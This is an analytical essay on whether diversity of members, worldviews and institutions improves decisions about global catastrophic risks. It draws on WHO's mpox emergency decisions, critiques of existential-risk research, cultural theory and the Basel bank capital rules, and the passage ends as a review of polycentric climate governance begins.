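# Does diversity of institutions and worldviews improve decisions about global catastrophic risks?

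## What diversity and decision quality mean in governing global risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, including human extinction. The term spread after Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published an edited book under that name in 2008, and writers still set different thresholds for it. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count any risk that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, describe a looser common usage, the death of a significant fraction of humanity or a significant loss of well-being worldwide. They rank Covid-19 among the recent events closest to a global catastrophe, though it killed far less than a tenth of the world's population. The Global Challenges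 Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, artificial intelligence in military decisions and near-Earth asteroids. Other lists add pandemics, engineered pathogens and supervolcanic eruptions.

No single body governs these risks. Governments negotiate binding rules at treaty conferences, often slowly. In July 2026, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, agreed that they needed further talks on the part of their Pandemic Agreement that deals with sharing pathogens (WHO, 2026), and two more weeks were set aside in November (WHO, *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG)*, 2026). UN agencies such as WHO run standing programmes, scientific panels assess evidence for governments, and national regulators license and inspect at home. Small coalitions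 of states also make their own agreements, such as the information-security pact of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which had six members when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the field in 2019. These bodies differ greatly in resources and powers. In the same survey, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and an inspection regime, while the convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no inspections.

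Whether more diversity would improve decisions about global catastrophic risks depends on what varies, what the participants are there to do, and what counts as a good decision.

### Three kinds of diversity

Membership diversity is how much the people or states in one body differ in nationality, discipline, sex or other background. Worldview diversity is how much the participants differ in values, assumptions and ways of framing a problem. Institutional diversity is how many separate bodies govern a risk and how much those bodies differ in design.

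Membership diversity is easy to read off an attendance list, but it is not a reliable sign of worldview diversity. Suppose thirty countries each send a delegate to a conference on pandemic spending, and all thirty delegates trained in the same school of economics. They might all weigh the cost of prevention against the average loss in past outbreaks. If that method gives too little weight to an outbreak worse than any on record, all thirty will make the same mistake, and adding a delegate from another country with the same training would not correct this.

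In the opposite case, officials who share a nationality and serve the same government frame a problem quite differently. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, quote a UN health security specialist on what happens when a health ministry asks its own treasury for money for "preparedness". Treasury officials want to know the return on the investment, and the two professions have no shared definition of what they are discussing.

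Institutional diversity can vary independently of both. Rhodes and Kemp describe two bodies that deal with asteroids but have different entry rules. Any UN member state may join the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, and 92 had done so by 2019. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group admits only participants able to contribute to a space mission. This is some institutional diversity for one hazard, but whether it brings any diversity of worldview depends on whom the two bodies recruit. A dozen agencies that all hired from one profession would have plenty of institutional diversity but hardly any diversity of worldview.

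### Advising, deciding and acting

Some people advise on a decision, some have the power to make or block it, and some have to act on the outcome. These roles were separate in July 2022, when WHO had to decide whether the spread of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest level of alert. A committee of independent experts advises on that question, and the WHO Director-General decides it. Most of the action then falls to states, whose rights and obligations in such an event come from the regulations outlined in WHO's *International health regulations*.

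Fifteen of the committee's sixteen members met with ten advisers on 21 July but did not reach a consensus (WHO, 2022). Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six favoured it, GDN Online reported. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway, against the majority, and described himself as a tie-breaker. According to The Conversation (2022), no Director-General had bypassed the committee in this way before. WHO then issued different recommendations for different groups of countries: those without cases were to step up surveillance, those with outbreaks were to trace contacts, and those with factories were to produce more vaccines and tests. WHO still uses this arrangement. In November 2026 it announced updated recommendations on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after the committee for that epidemic met (WHO, 2026).

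If the same fifteen people had decided by majority vote, there would have been no declaration that week. Under a consensus rule, where any member's objection blocks a decision, one opponent would have been enough to prevent it. Because they only advised, their disagreement did not prevent the declaration, and the Director-General learned from it that informed people read the evidence in opposite ways.

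The same diversity may help in one role and do harm in another. An extra adviser with an unusual outlook can notice something the rest have missed, and the decision-maker can ignore advice that seems mistaken. An extra member with a veto brings the same outlook but can also block the decision. It is harder to generalise about diversity among those who act. More states with working laboratories will find more cases of disease, but where one actor alone could do worldwide harm, for instance by releasing an engineered organism, each additional independent actor increases the chance that someone will.

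### Four measures of a good decision

Decision quality has at least four measures, and a body can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Accuracy is how close the beliefs behind a decision came to the truth. Researchers like it because they can score forecasts against events, but it doesn't measure whether anyone acts on those beliefs. In late 2019 a senior government adviser told Nathan and Hyams that the world would probably take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, when it would be too late. This was an excellent forecast, but it protected nobody. Climate policy has a larger gap between belief and action. As Nathan and Hyams point out, senior officials have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it.

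Process covers how a body reached its decision, including whether it looked for evidence, heard dissent, disclosed interests and gave reasons. Observers can judge this at the time, without waiting to see how the decision turns out. The record of the 2022 mpox meeting, for example, shows that WHO staff asked every participant about conflicts of interest and that WHO published the failure to agree. A careful process can still lead to the wrong decision. For this report's question, counting breadth of participation as part of good process would also make diverse bodies better by definition, and no evidence could then show otherwise.

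Timeliness is the interval between a warning and a decision. In 2022, thirty days passed between the first meeting of WHO's mpox committee, on 23 June, and the declaration of an emergency, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*. By the eve of the second meeting, WHO had counted 14,533 cases in 72 countries, up from 3,040 in 47 countries earlier in the outbreak. When mpox surged again, a new committee first met on 14 August 2024, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. Both committees were the same kind of body, so structure alone cannot explain the difference in speed. Neither interval includes the weeks before anyone called a meeting, and counting them could change the comparison considerably. A fast decision may also be a bad one. Research on the H1N1 influenza pandemic that Jehn and colleagues review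 concluded that people had overestimated its danger.

Results, meaning what happened to people after a decision, matter most and are the hardest to use in judging it. WHO ended the first mpox emergency on 11 May 2023, but that date alone cannot show whether the declaration shortened the outbreak, since changes in behaviour and growing immunity could have had the same effect. Counting disasters is also lopsided, because it captures failures to take needed action but tends to overlook wrong action, such as a costly or dangerous intervention against a threat that would have done little harm.

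### Why results tell so little about rare events

Judging decisions about catastrophes by their outcomes is difficult partly because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that a good body keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a poor one lets it rise to 1 in 100. Over twenty years, the good body has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe and the poor body has an 82 per cent chance. Twenty quiet years are therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the good body as under the poor one. An observer who began by thinking either body equally likely to be in charge should end up only about 55 per cent confident that it was the good one. Eighty quiet years, about the age of the United Nations, would raise the ratio to roughly two, and raising it to ten would take some 250.

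A single catastrophe would be far more informative, because it is ten times more likely in any year under the poor body, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Jehn and colleagues summarise Ćirković's work on a related problem, the "observation selection effect". People can observe only a history that allowed them to exist, so a long record of survival may make the world look safer than it was.

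Researchers can compare hospitals that use different procedures, but they also cannot rerun the decades since 1945 with different institutions to find out whether good judgement or good luck prevented a nuclear war. A reckless institution that has been lucky can have the same record as a prudent one, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Prudence can even look worse, because it costs money and its successes are things that did not happen. The evidence on diversity therefore comes mostly from indirect sources: forecasts on shorter-term questions, lesser emergencies such as mpox, the everyday performance of international organisations, and inquiries into disasters that fell short of global catastrophe.

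### Who studies and governs these risks

The people who research these risks are not a very diverse group. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open catalogue of publications in July 2024 for the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" (the latter usually means extinction or something of similar magnitude). They found 3,437 documents and grouped them by how many references they shared, which produced ten clusters of relevant research. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. About 75 per cent of authors were men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. The clusters on pandemics and biotechnology had nearly equal shares of men and women.

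These figures describe membership and don't show how much worldviews vary. The reference lists offer weak evidence of a shared outlook, since most of the newer strands link back to the same founding texts, but they probably cite those texts for their definitions, which one can use without sharing the outlook behind them. The search terms also affected the results. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, most likely because scholars were studying it long before either term existed. Jehn and colleagues recommend a more diverse field partly because, they argue, diverse perspectives typically lead to more solid conclusions. They do not test that claim, which is the one in dispute.

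The evidence about the people who govern is thinner. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people working on artificial intelligence or biotechnology, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people in companies and civil society. Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe; "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late", a UN health-security specialist said of pandemics. Some complaints concerned who takes part. One interviewee objected to policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few", referring to the narrow social background of scientists, and others thought that officials deferred too readily to technical experts. But interviewees most often mentioned short budget cycles, the self-interest of states and rivalry between UN agencies, and a more varied membership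 would not obviously remove any of these obstacles. Nathan and Hyams found the interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the sixteen may well have shared an outlook. The interviews also recorded perceptions and did not measure how well anyone decided.

### The positions in dispute

One position holds that a body decides better when its participants have different worldviews, because they notice different things and correct one another. Political theorists who defend this idea call it epistemic democracy. In a similar spirit, David Obura, who chairs the main intergovernmental scientific panel on biodiversity, calls for a larger share of power for Africa, Asia and Latin America and for more inclusive and adaptive governance in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Nature in global governance*. A second position favours diversity among bodies, holding that several centres of authority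 that act partly independently and adjust to one another will catch failures that a single centre would miss. This arrangement is known as polycentric governance. A third position holds that small, expert or like-minded bodies decide better because they can agree in time and carry out what they have agreed. These include "minilateral" bodies, made up of the few states whose agreement matters most.

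Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether people with different worldviews make different mistakes that cancel out or mostly make the same ones. People also disagree about whether diverse groups actually use what their members know, and whether uniform thinking caused the failures that critics blame on it. Even if diversity improves judgement, the delay and confusion it causes may outweigh the benefit. Better information alone cannot settle the questions of power, which are how many participants should be able to act on their own and how many should be able to stop the rest.

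## The case for bringing varied worldviews into one decision

Aristotle compared a political assembly to a feast to which many people contribute, and thought that a crowd could judge many things better than any single person. Epistemic democrats still argue this way, and leave aside whether people also have a right to take part. Stevenson's *The Wisdom of the Many in Global Governance* (2016) applies the argument to international institutions, and several researchers on catastrophic risk have since made similar arguments about their own field.

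### Inclusive institutions and correct decisions

Stevenson holds that every situation has a correct decision, whether or not anyone finds it. This is the decision that best resolves the problem with the fewest unintended bad effects. No procedure guarantees that a group will find it, but Stevenson expects the odds to rise with the number, diversity and competence of its members. They bring facts, experience and practical judgement, and question each other's contributions, so they discard more of the bad ideas.

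Some of the support comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. But the theorem requires people to judge independently, and on public questions they follow the same news and talk to one another. Stevenson therefore follows the political theorist Hélène Landemore in relying on "cognitive diversity", meaning different ways of seeing and interpreting the world and predicting what will happen. Landemore expects larger groups to be more diverse automatically, but Stevenson disagrees because people with the same training add little diversity.

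Global institutions should therefore be judged by whether people have the capacity to take part, whether the institutions contain as much cognitive diversity as possible, and whether the public has ways to share what it knows with those who decide.

People's capacity to join a debate on international affairs depends on their health, schooling and information. When Stevenson wrote, the UN counted more than 2.2 billion people in acute deprivation, which leaves little opportunity to take part. Citizens of rich countries are often ill-informed as well. Americans, for example, thought foreign aid took 27 per cent of the national budget, when the true share was below 1 per cent. The reforms Stevenson wants here, such as meeting basic needs and improving education and news coverage, are slow.

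On diversity within institutions, Stevenson's main example is the UN climate negotiations, which attract nearly 200 countries and up to 15,000 government delegates. Earlier, Stevenson and the political theorist John Dryzek had sorted the worldwide public debate on climate change into eight ways of framing the problem. Only two were well represented in the talks, and both assume that markets or regulation can reconcile economic growth with a stable climate. Delegates disagreed about targets and who should bear the cost, but hardly anyone raised the doubts about growth that are common outside the talks. Stevenson would widen the mix of people in the national ministries, negotiating teams and permanent secretariats where positions form. For the International Monetary Fund, which hired mostly economists with doctorates from North American universities, this would mean recruiting more staff from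 poorer countries, more mid-career officials and more social scientists from disciplines other than economics.

The climate example is good evidence that a body can have many members but few outlooks. It does not show whether the missing outlooks would have improved the outcome. The eight framings contradict one another, so some must be wrong in places, and a negotiation that considered all eight would still have had to work out which.

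The principle of public sharing concerns the link between consultation and decision. The World Trade Organization holds dialogues with campaign groups before its conferences, but it bars them from negotiating sessions and does not let them make statements at plenary meetings. Stevenson regards this as ineffective at best. In Stevenson's view, outsiders do not need a vote, and it may be enough to consult them early and involve them again when a policy takes effect, provided that decision-makers weigh what they heard. Much of the argument is therefore about advice, and it gives less support to granting more vetoes.

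Stevenson promises better decisions, "not faster ones", and concedes that inclusion slows agreement. This is a large concession for a spreading epidemic, because a decision that would have been right earlier may be wrong by the time it is made. Stevenson also calls the survey of institutions exploratory. It identifies where outlooks are missing but doesn't compare the results of more and less inclusive bodies.

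### Narrow values in the study of catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) direct a similar criticism at the researchers who study human extinction and advise governments about it. They argue that one outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the field. It combines transhumanism, the view that moving beyond present human biology is valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should have overriding weight, at least in some choices. Together these imply that an enormous, technologically advanced future population matters more than almost anything that happens to people now.

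Cremer and Kemp argue that the distortion starts with the definition of the risk. Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development. He explained this loss in terms of "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. By this definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would one that died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same class.

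Cremer and Kemp think the definition affects which dangers receive attention. Under it, a disaster that killed a great many people but left long-run technological progress intact would matter comparatively little. Researchers also favour hazards that they can imagine killing everyone directly, such as artificial intelligence, over hazards like climate change, which might do damage through failed harvests, conflict and broken infrastructure. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much each hazard adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given everything else that is going wrong at the time, rather than whether it could kill everyone by itself.

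The choice of remedies also narrows. If giving up advanced technology counts as a catastrophe in itself, banning a dangerous line of research looks like a poor solution. Writers in this tradition tend to recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, a policy called differential technological development. Bostrom has also discussed worldwide real-time surveillance as a defence against inventions that would let small groups destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian government could take over such a system, and they want citizens to debate such risks before anyone accepts them on their behalf.

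Cremer and Kemp make an observation that comes close to testing whether values shape the field's judgments. They say the same field is often readier to consider stopping dangerous research in biology than in artificial intelligence. They suggest this is because advanced AI is central to the future the field hopes for, whereas experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. They also mention the possibility that biological research is easier to stop, but say they have seen no convincing argument for it, which leaves the question open.

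Their proposals are fairly modest compared with their criticism. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible futures, and to state the values and assumptions behind their estimates. They also want the field to borrow from disaster research and climate science, where analysts consider the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response itself might do. They would recruit people with other values and disciplines, and send policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider pool of ordinary citizens for approval. They expect this to improve judgement partly because of the Hong-Page theorem, a mathematical result in which varied problem-solvers outperform individually better ones.

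### Unrepresentative views and mistaken views

Cremer and Kemp have good grounds for calling the techno-utopian approach unusual. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. But Cremer and Kemp themselves write that representativeness "says nothing" about whether the approach's foundations are right or wrong.

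Small groups with unpopular concerns have sometimes been the first to see a danger. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, cite Clair Patterson, who built a network of people worried about lead in the environment, and the chemists who discovered the depletion of the ozone layer. Filtering out minority concerns would have made decisions worse in both cases. But neither group needed unusual values to be right, so these examples are better evidence for including rare factual beliefs than for including rare moral theories.

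The argument from moral uncertainty is stronger. If nobody knows which ethical theory is true, a field that relies on one of them is exposed to all of that theory's errors. Consulting several theories reduces this risk, and would be prudent even if the dominant theory were the most likely to be correct. This is a reason to add other views, but it is not evidence that the dominant one is mistaken, and it does not determine how much weight each should have.

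Readers raised further objections under *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, the post Cremer published to accompany the paper. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the field.) One commenter complained that the paper often supported its claims with a citation or two where it needed an argument, and that it ignored the existing defence of differential technological development. Cremer complained that the field had adopted this policy with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. The same commenter asked how a democratic procedure would include future generations. This is a serious difficulty because people not yet born cannot attend an assembly, and the approach that Cremer and Kemp criticise at least tries to count them. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to refuse to tolerate catastrophic risks because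 the voters themselves are exposed to them, but that reasoning applies much less well to a danger facing people two centuries from now.

Cremer also reported in the post that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Several grantmakers in the field replied publicly that they would not penalise such criticism, and some offered to fund more of it. Both accounts may be true, because researchers will keep quiet if they merely expect a funder to be displeased, which can make a field look more united than it is.

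### Which differences to include

*Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of a May 2023 workshop on pluralism for Oxford and Cambridge researchers, gives four reasons for welcoming different methods and values. First, the evidence is so sparse that several starting assumptions are about equally reasonable, so it makes sense to hedge. Second, disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. Third, reducing risk takes political work, and broad coalitions help with that. Fourth, nobody can be certain which ethical theory is best. The eighteen signatories wanted more anthropologists, political scientists and peace researchers, more people from outside the United States and northern Europe, and a wider distribution of the power to fund research. They expected these changes to take time and money, cause more conflict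 and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

Commenters on the statement asked which differences it meant. One pointed out that "differences are a strength", taken literally, would call for more homophobes and more supporters of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the signatories plainly did not want. According to this objection, without a criterion the statement means only that some diversity is good, which everyone already accepts. Futerman agreed that drawing the boundary was difficult and thought that a more varied community would have to negotiate it. Futerman also claimed, more concretely, that if people working on AI had talked regularly with people working on geoengineering, the field would have considered a pause in AI development much sooner. This is the kind of benefit we would expect if the position were right, but there is no way to test whether it would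 have happened.

Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), in *We Have to Include Everyone*, are more specific about what an excluded group could contribute. Wells-Jensen, who is blind, watched a school theatre class improvise scenes in which two people, one of them blind, are caught in a house fire. In every scene the blind character either waited for rescue or was dragged out. But in a real fire, the lights may fail and smoke may make sight useless, so a person used to moving around without it would be the obvious guide. Wells-Jensen and Beard extend this to global disasters, using rules of thumb for injuries per death in natural disasters and wars to estimate roughly that a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might injure between a third and all of the survivors. The real ratios vary widely, but if the estimate is anywhere near right, recovery would depend on people with impairments, and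 planners would need to know how such people work.

This argument has the advantage of linking a particular experience to a particular task, but Wells-Jensen and Beard acknowledge that the evidence for it is thin. For instance, they suggest that disabled people may be more likely to have the humility and adaptability of good forecasters, but they know of no studies that have tested this.

Cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas developed with Michael Thompson and Steve Rayner, offers a general answer to which outlooks to include. It holds that there are only four basic ways of organising social relations, and that each produces its own view of what a problem is and how to solve it. The RSA's *A small flotilla of ideas is anyone waving* (2012) applies these views to the environment. People with a hierarchical outlook think nature needs careful management, and want scientists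 and political leaders to agree on a global framework for cutting and allocating emissions. Egalitarians see nature as fragile and want all citizens to change how they live. Individualists see it as resilient and generally trust markets and invention. Fatalists find nature unpredictable and expect little from any plan.

Verweij, Douglas and colleagues (2006) argue in *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* that successful policies tend to combine these perspectives, because each contains some experience that the others miss. They call such policies "clumsy", in contrast to "elegant" policies that follow a single outlook, and use global warming as an illustration. A clumsy climate policy might set a legal limit on emissions to satisfy people with a hierarchical outlook, let firms trade permits within that limit, and give local communities a say in where the revenue goes. A plan built on one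 outlook invites resistance from everyone who holds the others, and fails if its view of nature is wrong.

The theory is attractive for a body choosing its members because it replaces an endless list of differences with a short one. The climate case is weak evidence that combined policies fail less often. Nobody had solved global warming in 2006, so the case could show how far the outlooks diverge but could hardly show a combination succeeding. A proper test would classify a large sample of policies by outlook before anyone looked at the results, then compare how often each type failed. Classifying them first would reduce the risk of circularity, because an analyst who already knows that a policy worked can usually find traces of several outlooks in it. *Clumsy solutions and climate change* (Verweij, 2022) traces the climate work back to 1989 and notes that the idea has since attracted both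 praise and criticism.

Rival camps may also share a mistake. Cremer and Kemp accuse the techno-utopians of technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines manifesto-style documents from three opposed camps on AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which prioritises marginalised communities. It finds deterministic framings of AI risk in all three. Three documents are a small sample, but they suggest that a panel with one member from each camp could argue without questioning such an assumption.

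### When people disagree about values

All of these arguments assume that the participants share a standard for what makes one decision better than another. Yang and Sandberg think that diversity of knowledge and mental models helps groups solve problems, but that a varied group also needs commitment to common goals. Worldviews, however, differ in their goals as well. Critics of epistemic democracy therefore object that talk of a correct answer treats people who lost an argument about values as if they had made a mistake.

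Suppose a committee is considering a halt to some technology. Every member accepts that the halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the catastrophe would kill two billion people. The halt would therefore prevent 40 million deaths on average. They also agree that it would delay medicines that would have saved 50 million lives. A member who counts every death equally will oppose the halt. Another member thinks deaths in a general collapse are worse, because whole societies are lost with them, and counts each as one and a half ordinary deaths. For this member, the halt is equivalent to preventing 60 million ordinary deaths, which is enough to justify it. Neither member is mistaken about the facts, and more research of the same kind will not settle their disagreement.

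But if better evidence reduced the figure for the medicines to 30 million, both members would support the halt, and at 70 million both would oppose it. Their values decide the outcome only when the figure is between 40 and 60 million. Stevenson makes a similar point using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is "basic" for a person who would hold it in all conceivable circumstances, and "nonbasic" for one who would revise it if the facts were different. Someone who wants to prohibit child labour might reconsider if they learned that it was associated with higher school enrolment, whereas a strict pacifist would reject war whatever the evidence. Pooling knowledge can help settle nonbasic disagreements. Stevenson assumes that most disputes in global institutions are of this kind, but grants that this is an open question. The argument depends heavily on that assumption,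 which may hold better for disputes about vaccine supply than for those about geoengineering or nuclear deterrence.

A second reply appeals to minimal aims that nearly everyone shares. Cremer and Kemp observe that many ethical theories condemn human extinction, though for different reasons. Some philosophers object to the suffering it would cause and others to the loss of future generations. A decision-making body can therefore look for the best way to detect asteroids without settling what humanity is for. But people who share an aim may still disagree about what to sacrifice for it. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a pandemic, yet the response to Covid-19 divided people over how much freedom, schooling and income to give up for safety.

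Participants with varied worldviews can also improve the list of options, even when they would rank those options differently. Stevenson gives the example of Ebola outbreaks, which international agencies have mostly treated as sudden emergencies to stamp out at their source. Some development organisations point to deforestation, which brings people into closer contact with the animals that carry such viruses, while local communities may see the disease as a recurring one that they already have methods to control. A health official can learn of other options from both groups without sharing their values. This seems to me the most secure of the claimed benefits, because it doesn't require participants to agree on goals.

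Fairness is a separate reason for inclusion. People who will bear a risk arguably deserve a say in whether to take it, even if their participation does not affect the quality of the decision. Much of the writing on global democracy relies on this argument, which Stevenson deliberately sets aside. Fairness may be reason enough to widen a body's membership, but it is not evidence that wider bodies make better judgments.

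Stevenson also suggests a response to conflicts that no evidence could resolve. No single body has sole charge of most global problems, so people who reject how one body frames an issue are often free to set up another. This is an argument for having several bodies rather than for varied worldviews inside one.

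## The case for many separate institutions

Everyone in one institution may make a mistake that others avoid, and people who are ignored by one institution may get a hearing at another. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists at Indiana University, built a theory of government on these possibilities. Vincent Ostrom introduced it in 1961 with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, in an article on American metropolitan areas, where many towns and public agencies ran services with no single government in charge. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel economics prize in 2009, studied communities that managed natural resources themselves and concluded that they were likely to last only within a wider system with several levels of decision-making.

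### What makes a system polycentric

McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, pieces together a definition of polycentric governance from the Ostroms' many statements. Several centres have real authority and overlapping responsibilities, and they adjust to one another by competing, making contracts, cooperating or settling disputes under some general system of rules. If several regulators license the same kind of laboratory but never look at each other's decisions, the system is fragmented rather than polycentric. Regional offices that answer to one ministry are not fully polycentric either, because the ministry has the last word. The 1961 article treated it as an empirical question whether the centres in any given city worked as a system, and Vincent Ostrom later admitted that the article had neglected the general rules.

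McGinnis's definition of polycentric governance also includes a good result, an orderly society that does each job at an efficient scale. This would make polycentric governance successful by definition, so McGinnis uses "proto-polycentric" for a system that has the structure and the mutual adjustment, whether or not it achieves that result. The record of proto-polycentric systems is what matters here.

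Supporters claim four benefits for having many separate institutions. Institutions that try different policies at the same time discover sooner what works, and they can copy each other's successes. Each can fit its rules to local conditions, and if one fails, others are still working. The early evidence came from American policing, where the Ostroms' colleagues found that residents of more polycentric areas felt more secure and reported better relations with the police. But police forces fail often and locally, so they are far easier to compare than bodies that guard against a global catastrophe.

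### One rulebook for the world's banks

In banking, a single set of rules covered most of the world and went wrong. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agreed how much capital international banks should hold. Capital here is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other lenders. Romano (2014), in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, argued that these common rules led banks everywhere to adopt similar strategies, so that one regulatory error contributed to a global crisis.

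Romano (2019) gives the figures in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*. The basic capital requirement was 8 per cent of a loan, reduced for assets the committee considered safer. A bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 business loan, $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, and only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated securities made from bundles of mortgages. The $40 required for the mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

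The low weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when they went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s lenders were also making "subprime" mortgages to people with poor credit, and relying on rising house prices to get their money back. Rating agencies gave securities built from these loans the same high grades as before, so a bank could take more risk and earn more without holding more capital. Many of the buyers were foreign. In January 2007 commercial banks sponsored $714 billion in dollar-funded commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing, against such assets, and non-American banks accounted for $412 billion of it. When house prices fell, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped renewing credit to all of them. The banks then had to sell similar assets at the same time, which drove prices down further.

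Romano's main evidence that the rules mattered is that banks held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and were more heavily concentrated in them, although anyone could have bought them. This fits the argument, but banks also created these securities and kept stocks of them while waiting to sell, so some of the difference would have existed under any rules. The rules were also not fully uniform. American banks also faced a simple limit on total borrowing, and American regulators could have demanded more capital against subprime loans on their own authority, but were reluctant to, partly because both political parties wanted more people to own homes.

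Romano accepts that banks might have crowded into the same assets without the Basel rules, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else is hard to blame and no government would let all its banks fail at once. Romano's narrower claim is that the rules gave banks a common set of assets to crowd into. In a lecture reported in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), Romano said that with different incentives, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S."

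Individually cautious banks can also make the whole system less safe. Supervisors like a bank to spread its money across many kinds of asset, but if every large bank holds the same mix, one shock hurts them all. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) complained that Basel III, the version of the rules written after the crisis, ignored how alike the biggest institutions had become.

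Romano's remedy keeps the Basel framework but lets countries opt out of parts of it. A country would propose a departure, such as replacing the risk weights with a plain limit on borrowing, and other members would review it. They would monitor the effect of any approved departure on the global system and withdraw permission if it made the system more dangerous. Regulators could then compare results across countries. They could also run experiments at home, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did from 2004, when it relaxed a restriction for only some shares on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the commission changed the rule.

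### Lax regulators and failures that spread

If rules differ between countries, banks can move business to wherever the rules are weakest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Governments may then loosen their own rules to keep the business. *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets* (Ringe, 2016) reviews evidence of both. Banks tend to send funds to countries with lighter regulation and to buy other banks there. Before the financial crisis, Britain's financial regulator openly promoted a "light touch", and Ringe argues that it used this to attract business to London.

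Competition between countries to attract banks does not always weaken regulation. The research that Ringe reviews also found that banks favour countries with independent supervisors and strong legal protection for lenders. Switzerland and Britain have set capital requirements well above the Basel minimum, and HSBC has repeatedly threatened to leave London over regulation but has stayed. Competition can still weaken regulation, because a country that attracts banks with lax rules gains the jobs and taxes, while people elsewhere share the cost if a bank fails.

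Romano and Ringe can both be right, as a simple example shows. Suppose that ten countries regulate a dangerous activity, and that any rule has a 5 per cent chance of being disastrously wrong. If all ten adopt the same rule, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all fail together. If each adopts a different rule and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion, but the chance that at least one fails is 40 per cent. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. Separate rules are therefore much safer if a failure stays inside one country and the others can help, but eight times as dangerous as a common rule if one failure is enough to ruin everyone.

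Romano assumes that differences between banks would have contained the damage, but Ringe worries that the failure of a large bank spreads anyway. Ringe proposes a credible worldwide procedure for winding up failed banks without endangering the rest, which would make competition between regulators less harmful. Other hazards also differ in whether the damage spreads. If a country chooses the wrong crops for a colder climate, the famine stays within its borders if its neighbours chose differently, at least while they have food to spare. But a pathogen that escapes from the most poorly regulated laboratory can reach people whose own governments were careful.

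Recent departures from Basel have not followed Romano's procedure. In mid-2025 Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame Bank Capital Requirements and the Future of International Standard Setting* reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were delaying parts of Basel III, citing American inaction. It warned of a race to the bottom. That December a Jamaica Gleaner column (2025) noted that Stephen Miran, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had questioned the extra capital required of the world's most important banks. Christie, in *Basel Under Siege*, expects common standards to survive an American retreat because the system is slow and technical. Countries that delay because a rival has delayed are all moving in the same direction rather than testing alternatives.

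### What studies of climate governance have found

Elinor Ostrom proposed in 2009 that climate policy should rely on many centres of decision-making instead of waiting for one global treaty. She expected this to bring more learning and innovation, and in time better results. In *Polycentric Climate Governance* (2024), Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema reviewed the research that followed. They searched for work published since 2015 on polycentric efforts to limit climate change and found 86 articles. After excluding purely theoretical work and studies that did not fit their questions, they analysed 28.

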